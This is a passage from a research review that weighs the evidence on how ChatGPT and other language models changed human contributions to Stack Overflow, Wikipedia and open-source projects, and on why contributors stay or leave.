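Burtch and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion. The average age of accounts asking questions began to rise after ChatGPT's release, and they infer that newer users were leaving. Xue and colleagues also find stronger effects among inexperienced users, along with significant declines in the number of new users and in the share who stayed. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Quinn and Gutt that reports an 18.2% fall among casual users.

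Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a new user. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count a user's earlier posts, while Burtch and colleagues use the age of the account. A programmer who opened an account in 2013 and has posted twice is "inexperienced" by the first measure but long-established by the second. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did find a sharp drop in posting among people with one to ten earlier posts, whom many other researchers would call beginners. Burtch and colleagues look at account age only for people who ask questions, so their measure can't show whether experts have stopped answering.

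The findings of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues do conflict with those of Burtch and colleagues on first-time posters. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for others to resolve. The choice of comparison may explain the difference. If first-time posts also fell on the mathematics and Russian sites, Stack Overflow's fall would look small compared with theirs but large compared with its own previous year.

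Losing experienced users mostly reduces the supply of human-written answers now, while losing newcomers reduces the number of people who might become experienced users later. The 8% figure for first-time posters is less reassuring because the next group, which someone who first posted in 2023 would have joined after that post, was 22% below the expected level.

### Did the remaining questions get better?

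ChatGPT does not seem to have replaced only duplicate and careless questions, whose loss would hardly matter. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked each post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) five weeks after it appeared. They expected the share of posts with negative scores to fall if ChatGPT was removing bad questions, but it stayed flat. The share of questions with positive scores rose slightly for a while, mostly as the share scoring zero fell. The shares for answers did not change. The team also cites an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, too few to explain a 25% fall in posting.

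Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, examined the content of the posts rather than the votes. They used about six million posts from June 2021 to May 2023 and compared the second year with the first. The average question was steady at about 39 lines before ChatGPT's release and reached about 43.5 lines six months after it. In their difference-in-differences model, question length rose by 6% to 8% of a standard deviation, a small change relative to the usual variation between questions. For the Python code that people included, the increase reached 21% of a standard deviation.

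Helic and Santos also estimated the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions. Because the questions had no difficulty labels, they trained a classifier on 2,360 practice problems from LeetCode, an interview-preparation site for programmers that labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and then applied it to Stack Overflow. Questions about web development, Python and Java shifted from easy to medium difficulty, with no clear change in hard questions.

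This difficulty measure may be unreliable. The classifier scored almost perfectly on LeetCode problems held back for testing, but each problem appeared in the data in four programming languages. Unless Helic and Santos kept all four versions of a problem in the same set, training or test, most of the test problems also appeared in the training data in another language. The classifier may also be much less accurate on Stack Overflow questions, because these are typically about code that fails for an unknown reason, while LeetCode problems are self-contained puzzles with known solutions.

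The other studies also suggest that questions became harder or better. Burtch and colleagues find more long words, a crude sign of complexity. Xue and colleagues report a substantial rise in average quality and offer two explanations: people took simpler and lower-quality questions to ChatGPT, and those who still posted used the time ChatGPT saved them to write better questions.

These results can be consistent with flat vote counts. A hard question about an obscure database fault may be valuable to the few people who have the fault but go unseen by everyone else, so it gets no more upvotes than an easy one. Votes also depend on how many people visit. Helic and Santos find that average question scores fell by about half over two years, and that the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Part of the decline is probably due to older questions having had longer to collect votes, a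 problem that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues avoid with their five-week limit.

However, a longer or more polished question doesn't necessarily reflect more human effort. Someone might paste three failed fixes from ChatGPT into a Stack Overflow question, which makes it longer and probably more useful, but a model wrote part of it. There is fairly good evidence of a shift away from easy questions, but weaker evidence that people write better questions than before.

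### Thirty programming languages over three years

Most of these results end in the spring of 2023, but Han and colleagues follow Stack Overflow until November 2025, analyzing 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages. They use an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes level or slope after an event with a known date. They extend the trend from the two years before ChatGPT and measure how far the later numbers depart from it, without using another site for comparison.

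Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions across the 30 languages was about 80% below the extended trend, with declines in every language. Attributing the whole 80% to AI requires assuming that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else reduced the number of questions, which becomes harder to defend each year. Part of the fall may also be indirect, because once enough people stop answering, others have less reason to ask.

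The differences between programming languages are better evidence of the cause. Questions declined more steeply in languages that had many on Stack Overflow before ChatGPT, such as Python, than in languages that had few, such as Fortran and Prolog. Models usually perform better in languages with more examples to learn from, so one would expect this pattern if people were leaving for AI. The number of earlier questions explains about 23% of the variation between languages, a correlation of roughly −0.48. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.45 for the first six months, using 69 topics and the number of GitHub projects in each language.

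Burtch and colleagues found a similar pattern across topics. Python, CSS (a language for styling web pages) and Pandas (a data-analysis library) were among the most affected, while topics such as Amazon's cloud services and Docker (a tool for packaging software) were relatively unaffected. Problems with those tools often depend on a company's private set-up, which ChatGPT had no access to. Stricter moderation would not obviously affect Python more than Docker. Saturation might, because Python already had more answers, but it doesn't explain why the pattern appeared so soon after ChatGPT's release.

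Han and colleagues' finding that advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% of the total applies only to Python. One of Alibaba's openly available Qwen language models graded 30 randomly chosen questions a day. Intermediate questions fell from 53.3% to 35.1% of the total, less steeply than basic ones.

Helic and Santos found that medium-difficulty questions gained share in the first six months. The other study found that intermediate questions had lost much of their share after three years. The two studies define difficulty differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the shift is what one would expect as newer models became able to answer harder questions.

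Han and colleagues tested the model's grading on the 124 questions, out of 324, that four trained annotators all graded the same way. The other 200 were presumably harder to classify, so the test probably overstates how well the model grades an ordinary question. Random errors would be unlikely to produce such a large shift over time, but a systematic error could produce some of it. For instance, the model might treat long questions as advanced, and questions were getting longer. A second model gave similar results, but it might have the same bias.

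Han and colleagues also measured the complexity of the code in each question by counting its decision points, such as conditions and loops, which doesn't require a language model's judgement. Across the 13 programming languages with enough code, complexity rose after ChatGPT's release, but only by about 4.9% relative to the earlier trend. This supports the finding that questions became more advanced, but it is little evidence that the share of advanced questions really more than tripled.

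Han and colleagues go further than their data when they write that the decline in easy questions is concentrated in topics with plenty of existing data. In those topics, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions became steeper by 0.13 percentage points after ChatGPT. In topics with little data, it became steeper by almost as much, 0.11 points, but that change was not statistically significant. This may only be because questions in those topics are rare, which makes the estimate much less certain. It doesn't show that easy questions did not decline there.

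### A larger share of far fewer questions

A rough calculation suggests that the number of advanced questions fell even though their share more than tripled. The site received about 100,000 questions a month around the start of 2023 and about 3,900 in December 2025. If 15% of the earlier questions and 53.8% of the later ones were advanced, the monthly number of advanced questions would have fallen from 15,000 to about 2,100, or by 86%. Basic questions, whose share dropped from 33.5% to 6.7%, would have fallen from 33,500 to about 260, or by more than 99%.

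The advanced share of questions grew to about 3.6 times its earlier level, enough to offset a fall of up to about 72% in total questions. The total fell by 96%, so the number of advanced questions fell too.

This calculation is illustrative because it applies shares for Python questions to totals for the whole site. The true number of advanced questions could be higher or lower, depending on the mix in other languages, but only an extreme difference from Python would reverse the result. Even if every question in December 2025 had been advanced, there would have been only 3,900, about a quarter of the earlier 15,000.

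Some of this loss would probably have happened without AI. The total is 80% below the old trend and the advanced share is 3.6 times as high, so the number of advanced questions would be about 28% below what the trend predicted, assuming that their share would otherwise have stayed at 15%. This estimate is sensitive to the size of the total decline. If the total were 90% below trend, the number of advanced questions would be 64% below it.

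## Natural experiments on Wikipedia and open-source software

Programmers usually post on Stack Overflow because they are stuck, so if a chatbot solves the problem first, nobody needs to ask or answer the question. But Wikipedia and open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) still need maintenance when strangers stop asking for help, and people do that work because they want the articles and programs to be good. Even if ChatGPT correctly tells someone that a bridge has reopened, the Wikipedia article on the bridge stays out of date until an editor corrects it. Similarly, a fault in a shared program remains until someone changes the code.

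The large falls on Stack Overflow are therefore a poor guide to AI's effects elsewhere. On Wikipedia, the paradox of reuse predicts a slower loss, because a fall in readers eventually leads to a fall in new editors. Wagner and Jiang predict a more direct loss in *Death by AI*. They argue that editors will contribute less because they see less need for their work and more competition from AI. But AI also makes articles and code easier to write, so the number of contributions could rise.

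### Articles that ChatGPT can imitate

If people use ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, the articles that ChatGPT can reproduce well should suffer most. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, tested this on popular English articles. They collected the 1,000 most-viewed pages of each month from July 2015 to November 2023 and kept the 2,206 articles created since January 2020. They then asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an encyclopedia article for each title.

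The team compared the two versions by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the two lists matched. They labelled articles with above-median scores "similar" to ChatGPT's output and the rest "dissimilar". They then used a difference-in-differences model to compare how monthly views and edits changed in the two groups between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, controlling for article length, month of creation and a general time trend.

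For articles up to six months old, similar articles lost about 29,000 monthly views each relative to dissimilar ones, with a plausible range of roughly 15,000 to 43,000. They also lost about seven monthly edits each, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 14 to a slight gain, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The team reports a greater decline in editing in the abstract but calls the evidence suggestive in the body of the paper. When the team included older articles, the effect on views persisted but the effect on edits shrank to about zero.

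"Decline" is also misleading, because activity on similar articles hardly changed after adjustment for the controls. The gap opened mainly because dissimilar articles gained views and edits. ChatGPT may have prevented the same growth in similar articles, or something unrelated may have drawn people to the dissimilar ones.

The similarity score also has a weakness. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, but every article in the six-month comparison after ChatGPT's release dates from June 2022 or later. Popular new articles are often about recent events, which the training data couldn't have covered. An article on a new sports season might score highly just because such articles follow a familiar format, even though ChatGPT couldn't have provided the results. The articles in the before and after periods are also mostly different ones, so a change in the kind of news people looked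 up could affect the comparison.

The effect on views is still plausible, and there are good reasons to expect a weaker effect on edits. Lyu and colleagues point out that most readers want a quick fact, which a chatbot can supply. Editors often contribute because they find it satisfying or want to give something back, and ChatGPT doesn't remove those motives. Some may lose interest as their audience shrinks, but that could take longer than the single year in the data.

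### Language editions with and without ChatGPT

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared whole language editions instead of individual articles. Six of the twelve languages, including English and Arabic, are mostly spoken where ChatGPT was available. The other six, including Farsi and Vietnamese, are mostly spoken in countries where it was banned or otherwise unavailable for most or all of 2023. The team used records from January 2021 to January 2024 and adjusted for each edition's own trend and seasonal pattern.

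After ChatGPT's release, page views rose in five of the six Wikipedia editions whose readers had access to it, by 7.5% in English and 18.3% in Arabic. They also rose in five of the six editions without access, by as much as 30.3% in Farsi. The team suggests that ChatGPT may have limited growth where people could use it. The simple average is consistent with this, at about 8% for the editions with access and 16% for those without. But results vary so much within each group that a gap of this size could easily be chance. Views of Russian Wikipedia, for example, fell slightly even though ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia.

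Changes in edits did not follow access to ChatGPT. Edits rose by about 24% in Arabic and fell by about 22% in Urdu, although both had access. English edits rose by an estimated 5%, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 21%. The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse like Stack Overflow's, but it could easily have missed a modest decline.

These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who argue that differences between articles can't be seen in totals for a whole edition. If readers visit some articles less and others more, the total may not change.

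Elena Simperl, one of the researchers who compared the language editions, says in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers* that the work did not confirm the most alarmist scenario. But she adds that AI companies' scrapers are straining Wikipedia's servers, a problem that does not depend on editors leaving.

### Fewer people in Wikipedia's discussions

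Besides writing articles, Wikipedia editors argue on public pages about which sources to trust, what an article should leave out and what the site's rules should be. These discussions are also human-written data, and they record the editors' judgements and often their reasons.

Reeves and colleagues studied nearly 25 years of English Wikipedia and found that participation in these discussions has shrunk, especially in debates about policy. At the peak, about 7% of active editors took part in policy discussions in a given month, but by June 2025 only 0.8% did. The share who edited policy and project pages fell from 9.7% to 3.5%, while the share who discussed individual articles barely changed, at just over 9%. Editors have also become more specialised since 2020. Someone who starts a session by editing articles is now more likely to stick to articles than to move on to a discussion.

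The team tested whether ChatGPT contributed to this by comparing discussion and policy pages with articles before and after its release. Relative to article edits, edits to policy and project pages dropped by 22% and edits to policy discussions by 25%. The equation behind these estimates gives every type of page the same underlying trend, but policy discussion had already been shrinking faster than article editing for years. Some of the apparent sudden drop may therefore be that older decline. In a separate test of month-to-month changes, the team found no lasting shift in edits or editors.

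This comparison uses article editing as its baseline, so it can't detect a fall in article edits. If ChatGPT had reduced all types of editing by 10%, the comparison would have shown no effect.

The drop in participation in policy discussions matters partly because AI gives editors more to decide. In March 2026, for example, English Wikipedia's editors decided to block content written by language models after a long and sometimes heated debate.

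### A translation tool on Korean Wikipedia

On Korean Wikipedia, by contrast, a volunteer supported by the association Wikimedia Korea released a translation tool called WikiVault in spring 2025. It uses a language model to translate English Wikipedia articles into Korean, and it also adapts the links, citations and templates, which ordinary translation tools handle badly. WikiVault automatically tags the edits people make with it, so Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, could trace its output without guessing which text came from a machine. The table shows how much of Korean Wikipedia's activity involved the tool in its first ten months.

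| Measure | With WikiVault | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

Nearly 80% of these editors had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying WikiVault. The tool mostly increased the output of people already committed to the site and brought in few new editors.

A model drafted much of that 27%, and almost all of the new WikiVault articles were translations, so counting articles or text would make the growth look healthier than it is. The translations give Korean readers a great deal they didn't have before, but they add little new information for a developer who already trains on English Wikipedia. It is also unclear how much of the Korean wording was written by a person. Some editors compared the translation closely with the original, while at least one usually published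 first and planned to review later.

It's harder to say whether WikiVault replaced human writing. Editors kept producing articles with no English counterpart at roughly the same rate, so there is no sign that editors as a whole abandoned Korean subjects for easy translations. Some of the translated articles would probably never have existed without it. One editor translated an article he had been putting off for two decades. But Song and colleagues do not estimate how much the 55 editors would have translated by hand.

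The team also matched 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to others created in the same week, on the same broad topic and with an English counterpart. In the week of creation, editors were 13.6 percentage points more likely to remove text from the WikiVault articles. There was no similar increase in editing over the following weeks, and after twelve weeks the WikiVault articles were still about 65% longer than the others.

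In the week after a WikiVault edit, older articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely than comparable articles to receive an edit from someone other than a bot. By the fourth week, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some of these follow-up edits may have come from the person who made the WikiVault edit, tidying up a translation.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the translations. One administrator mentioned 3,366 awaiting review. Volunteers set up a separate list for unreviewed WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it, but the backlog persisted. In February 2026 the community limited how many times a day each editor could use the tool.

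### Italy's four-week ban

Open-source programmers share much of their work on GitHub, where the public record includes both code and people's judgements of it. A simple comparison of programmers who use ChatGPT with those who don't could misstate AI's effect on this work, because keen or skilled programmers may have adopted it sooner and might have produced more anyway.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provided a better test. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and it lasted until late April. It applied to everyone in the country at once, for reasons unrelated to software development. If Italian programmers' activity then changed relative to activity in similar countries, the loss of ChatGPT is a likely cause.

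Two teams used the ban in this way, with different results.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and after the ban began | Eight weeks before, four weeks of ban, four weeks after |
| Output without ChatGPT | No clear overall change | 6.4% lower |
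| Less experienced users | Produced more without ChatGPT | Produced more with ChatGPT |

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that about 23% of users recorded any output on a given day, and that Italy's ChatGPT ban made no clear difference to that figure. But the ban did reduce how many Italian users closed issues (reports of faults or requests for changes). On an average day about 1.4% of users closed one, and the ban lowered this by 0.45 percentage points, or nearly a third. Less experienced users, defined as those who created their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, though the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down with faulty answers or distracting them.

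In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue that a few days are too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They counted new projects, uploads of code and pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject). They found that losing ChatGPT reduced this output by 6.4% over the full period. People also used 8.4% fewer new programming languages, which the team treats as a measure of learning.

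The longer period is better suited to the question, but it gives other differences between countries more time to affect the result. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. One day is about 5% of the working days in a four-week ban, which is close to the size of the estimated effect, so the result depends on how well the comparison accounts for such differences. The ban is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT modestly increased output, but not that the increase was exactly 6.4%.

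Bonabi and colleagues' result for knowledge sharing is more relevant to human-made data. Their measure, which combines pull request reviews, discussions and newly opened issues, rose by 9.6% when Italians regained access to ChatGPT. More experienced programmers accounted for more of the increase. ChatGPT may have encouraged public conversation on these projects, although it seems to have replaced it on Stack Overflow. A programmer who uses a chatbot to understand unfamiliar code still has to comment on the project's page if she wants its maintainers to change anything. The 9.6% rise came after access returned, so it doesn't measure how much discussion Italy lost during the ban.

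Like other counts of GitHub activity, these two studies cannot show how much of the code or comments people wrote themselves. The results also date from when GitHub's Copilot only completed blocks of code. Tools that can prepare and submit a whole change could have a very different effect.

Many Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped within days. Copilot was still available, as were rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound, though they note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. Bonabi and colleagues tested for switching and VPN use and concluded that neither affected their results much. If either did, losing all AI help would probably have a larger effect than the 6.4% they measured.

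### Reports that take longer to check than to write

More issues and pull requests help a project only if they are worth reading. The maintainers of curl, a free program that a huge number of devices and apps rely on to transfer data, used to pay for reports of security faults. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, complained that people were sending in long, confident reports, apparently written by chatbots, of faults that did not exist. In July 2025 he said that about 5% of that year's reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. Someone can generate a false report in minutes, but several members of a small security team may have to spend hours checking it.

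Stenberg first threatened to ban people who submitted such reports. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports, which removed the main reason to send speculative ones but also ended a reward for honest researchers.

He did not object to AI itself. In autumn 2025 he welcomed a long list of suspected faults that a researcher had found with AI tools, and curl's developers fixed dozens of them. The problem is that when people submit a model's claims without checking them, the maintainers have to do the checking. Their rejections are also human-made data and might be useful for training a model to recognise bad reports, but they take time that volunteers could have spent on the program.

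Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI help in 2025. Both rules rely heavily on contributors' honesty, since a maintainer often can't tell whether someone used AI to write a piece of code. Open-source projects don't control the chatbots their contributors use, whereas Korean Wikipedia could limit WikiVault directly because its community controls the tool and can see when people use it.

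## Why contributors stay or leave

Most people who stop contributing to a site never explain why. When a programmer who used to answer five questions a week on Stack Overflow stops, the public record doesn't include his reason. He may have run out of questions he could help with, fallen out with a moderator, or seen a chatbot produce in seconds the kind of answer people used to thank him for. The reason matters because a site's owners can address some of these causes but can do almost nothing about others.

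Researchers and contributors have proposed five main explanations, each of which predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fewer people to help | Answering declines as questions and readers disappear, even among people with no complaint |
| Less recognition for skill | Experts leave once AI answers look like theirs |
| Hostile moderation | Losses begin before ChatGPT, especially among people whose posts moderators closed |
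| Objection to AI training | People leave or withdraw their work when they learn that AI developers use it |
| Loss of easy tasks | Newcomers stop coming back, while regulars stay |

Several of these could be true at once. Many people may also no longer need the site. Vincent Schmalbach, the freelance developer ITPro interviewed, says he used Stack Overflow ten times a day before AI. Now, when he searches Google, he usually just reads the AI-generated summary at the top.

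### What an upvote changes

The best evidence about why people keep contributing comes from a randomised experiment on Stack Overflow that ended just before ChatGPT's release. Between June and October 2022, Wachs and colleagues anonymously upvoted randomly chosen new questions, then followed 22,856 people, most of whom had received none of these upvotes and the rest one or two. None of them knew they were in an experiment. An upvote earns the asker 10 reputation points, and the median person in the study had only 15, so one upvote could raise that person's reputation by two-thirds.

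Within four weeks, 28.8% of the people with an extra upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote made no further difference, and the extra upvote affected first-time posters about as much as experienced users. The effect on answering persisted at twelve weeks, by which time the effect on asking had faded.

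Upvotes also raise a question in Stack Overflow's rankings, so more people see it and it is more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this visibility explains little of the increase in asking but a substantial share of the increase in answering. People who receive help apparently become more willing to help strangers. If so, losing answerers also reduces the number of future answerers, because fewer askers will get the help that leads some of them to start answering.

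One weakness is that about a fifth of the sampled questions had been deleted by the follow-up, and the group without extra upvotes lost more people. The team found that the results held even under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out.

An extra upvote raised the share of people who posted anything from 36.1% to 38.8%, a small effect compared with Stack Overflow's decline. Removing all feedback might have a larger effect than adding one upvote, but the experiment can't measure that.

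The upvotes also went to both good and bad questions, so the results show that people respond to approval but don't show that experts need recognition for their skill. An experiment by Jiang (2025), which Wachs and colleagues describe, tested that more directly by randomly upvoting answers from people who were already active answerers. Those people went on to write 15% more answers. On Wikipedia, symbolic awards have increased the share of editors who stay by roughly 20%.

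### Experts and "signal compression"

Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland's business school, argues that AI has weakened the recognition experts receive. If anyone can generate an answer that looks expert, readers can't easily tell who spent years learning the subject. Ching calls this "signal compression", because the visible gap between expert and non-expert contributions shrinks. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that he analysed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Less established contributors tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up as those of high-reputation users did.

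The timing of the faster departures makes them difficult to attribute to AI. InfrastructureNews dates them to 2022 in one passage and to after 2022 in another. ChatGPT can't have caused a change that began before its release at the end of November 2022. The long decline in questions had also left established users with less to answer. A 17-month window is too short to compare a long period of that earlier decline with a long period after ChatGPT's release.

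Departures also don't show why contributors left. Ching says people leave because their expertise "is no longer distinct from a chatbot's answer", but they might also leave because there are fewer interesting questions, fewer people read the answers, or they are angry with the company that runs the site. A better test would compare topics that lost similar numbers of questions. If Ching is right, experts should leave fastest from the topics where a chatbot's answers look most like theirs.

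Evidence from sites where people want to impress employers gives some support to the general idea. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for short-term jobs. An application written for a particular job used to be a sign of a good candidate because it took effort, but it lost that value once language models could write one. *When Generative AI Devalues Quantity Signals* examines HackerRank, a site where programmers solve practice problems and employers have treated the number solved as evidence of skill. After ChatGPT's release, less skilled users moved on to harder problems, while highly skilled ones withdrew.

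Some people answer questions on Stack Overflow to show employers what they can do, and they might well leave when their answers become less valuable as evidence of skill. Others answer because they enjoy helping, and they have less reason to stop just because a chatbot can write fluently. Ching's explanation is plausible for some experts, but his study doesn't show how many it applies to.

### Newcomers without easy questions

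Many people who answer questions on Stack Overflow and its sister sites began by asking a basic one, and chatbots now answer many of those basic questions. In a study reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Sharma and Li found that the fall in Stack Overflow questions after ChatGPT's release was concentrated in the most common ones, with posts on existing topics down 13.4%. People who never ask a first question may not stay long enough to become experts who help others.

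Junlei Du and colleagues followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025 and calculated the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving. Their preprint, posted in August 2026, is still under review. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes it in detail.

| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 47% |
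| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

Among people with at least ten recorded interactions, retention on the first pair of sites fell from 57.7% to 54.1%, but the change was not statistically significant. This fits the loss of easy tasks better than Ching's account, in which established users leave at an increasing rate. The two findings can both be true, because someone can have ten interactions without a high reputation, and the sites are different.

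Du and colleagues interpret the results as showing larger losses where AI can more easily produce answers that users can check. The losses fit this pattern in percentage points, but in relative terms Cooking and Travel lost slightly more than the science sites, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the two sites that involve a lot of code. One of those sites is about AI, and ChatGPT may have brought it curious visitors who asked one question and never intended to stay.

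A newcomer who doesn't return may also have taken her second question to a chatbot. She may still be learning, and she might never have become an answerer anyway. To test the worry about future experts, researchers would have to spend several years following people who started with chatbots and count how many eventually help others.

On Wikipedia the easy tasks still exist, but a language model makes it tempting to skip them. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their editing. Beginners traditionally started with small changes and learned the rules gradually. With a model, they can draft an entire article on their first day, but they then have to judge whether its claims are accurate, its sources real and its tone neutral. They haven't yet learned how, and other editors may reject the article.

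Experienced editors did much better. They used models to take on a wider range of work, knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's rules, and received positive responses from other editors.

These interviews help explain how a model can interrupt someone's learning, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether it makes people leave. All 16 interviewees had chosen to use language models, and the researchers did not seek out people who had quit. Only four of the 16 had edited for less than two years, and one of those had already made more than 5,300 edits.

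Newcomers may also receive less help when other people can't see the effort behind their work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written code contributions, asked about the imbalance between the effort of contributing and reviewing. In 57% of the usable answers, respondents described explaining and mentoring in proportion to the effort they saw. A beginner who works hard on a first contribution and then has a model polish the description could therefore look like someone who did no work.

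### Two complaints about moderation

Stack Overflow users complained about closed and deleted questions well before ChatGPT. Peter Huber, a user quoted by Techzine, wants the site to help people improve their posts instead of removing them. But people who still care enough to complain may not be typical of those who left.

The moderators, who are mostly unpaid, have also been angry. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied a June 2023 strike by moderators and other contributors across Stack Exchange. They analysed 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees.

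In late May 2023, the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging AI-generated content. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with the private version. Moderators used the chat service Discord to organise a strike, and volunteers stopped moderating and contributing. The AI policy triggered the strike, but Wu and colleagues trace the anger to years of the company making decisions without the community, including in a 2019 dispute that badly damaged trust. Some contributors later moved to the alternative sites Codidact and TopAnswers.

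Huber wanted moderators to remove less, while the strikers wanted to be free to remove AI-generated posts. An owner who relaxed moderation to retain people like Huber might therefore lose the volunteers who keep the site usable. The interviews convincingly explain why committed people went on strike, but they can't show how many ordinary contributors left for the same reason.

### When the work becomes training data

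Evidence that AI training makes people contribute less comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures that anyone can use. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peukert and colleagues, who found that photographers uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures entered an AI training dataset.

This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because it records what photographers did. It is also more specific than a fall in activity after ChatGPT's release, since the photographers were responding to the use of their own work. But some may have objected on principle, while others may have wanted payment or feared competition from AI-generated images. Photographers may also hope that free pictures will bring in paid work, so they could have more to lose than people who answer programming questions.

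Some Stack Overflow contributors had a similar grievance in 2024, when the company partnered with OpenAI. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report from that May about users who sabotaged their own posts in response. Sabotage can damage existing answers as well as reduce the supply of new ones. However, a few angry users are enough to prompt such a report, so it is weak evidence about contributors in general.

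The strikers' complaints show that people can object to how a company handles their work without objecting to its reuse. Wu and colleagues found that the strikers worried about AI reproducing answers without crediting the people who wrote them. The strikers also opposed the company's move to shut down the public "data dump", a downloadable copy of the network's content. Shutting it down would have made it harder for AI developers to take the answers for free, but the strikers had written those answers for anyone to use. Some community members began archiving the data themselves.

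Paying contributors might not solve the problem. Earlier research reviewed by Wachs and colleagues found that money tends to weaken people's other reasons for helping. Someone who answers a question as a favour to a stranger may stop seeing it as a favour if the site offers fifty cents for the answer.

### What happens when a site bans AI answers

*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar and colleagues, tested the effects of Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers by comparing the site with AskProgramming, a Reddit community. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone relative to those on AskProgramming, and they received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors seems to have fallen. The paper's online appendix reports a larger drop in answering among people with higher reputations, even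 though a ban should help if AI answers drive experts away by making skill less visible.

Borwankar and colleagues think that people who see AI as a threat to their identity as experts work harder to display their knowledge when a site is reserved for humans. However, Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, which makes the effects of the ban very hard to separate from those of ChatGPT. Posting about programming held up on Reddit, so anyone comparing the two sites could easily blame the ban for posts that Stack Overflow lost to ChatGPT. Answers might also have become longer because the easy questions had gone.

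The team reports that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT supports its findings. The Italian ban came later than Stack Overflow's, so it did not overlap with ChatGPT's launch. But the two bans differ in kind, because Stack Overflow's left people free to use ChatGPT everywhere else.

Borwankar and colleagues also ran an experiment with 440 people recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. Each person imagined answering a question on a forum that had banned AI and rated how their behaviour would change, from −2 (an extreme decrease) to 2 (an extreme increase). The average rating was 0.62 for effort, 0.38 for friendliness and 0.11 for depth of knowledge.

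These are stated intentions, and participants who compared the two policies side by side could probably guess that a ban was supposed to make them try harder. The responses therefore give only some support to the idea that people put more effort into answers under a ban. They can't explain why people wrote fewer answers, because the scenario assumed that participants would answer.

*Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Wang and Zheng, 2024) compares Stack Exchange forums that banned AI-generated content with a synthetic control built from forums that did not. ChatGPT was available to users of both groups of forums. The paper finds that the bans reduced the number and quality of questions and answers, and that fewer questions were resolved.

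One proposed explanation is that people replaced some of the banned AI answers with their own, but these were worse on average. With fewer and poorer answers available, others had less reason to ask questions, especially good ones. One remaining problem is that the forums chose whether to adopt a ban. A forum with a serious influx of AI answers might have been more likely both to ban them and to decline.

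Both studies found that posting fell, but they reached different conclusions about whether answers improved. This might be partly because longer answers with more upvotes don't necessarily solve more problems, and partly because the studies used different comparison sites.

Even if a ban on chatbot answers reduces total posts, it may not reduce the supply of human-written data. Suppose a forum receives 100 answers a week, 30 of them from chatbots. If a ban removes those 30 and people write 10 more, the total falls to 80, but human-written answers rise from 70 to 80. Such a gain is consistent with Wang and Zheng's explanation, but it could disappear if people then asked fewer questions.

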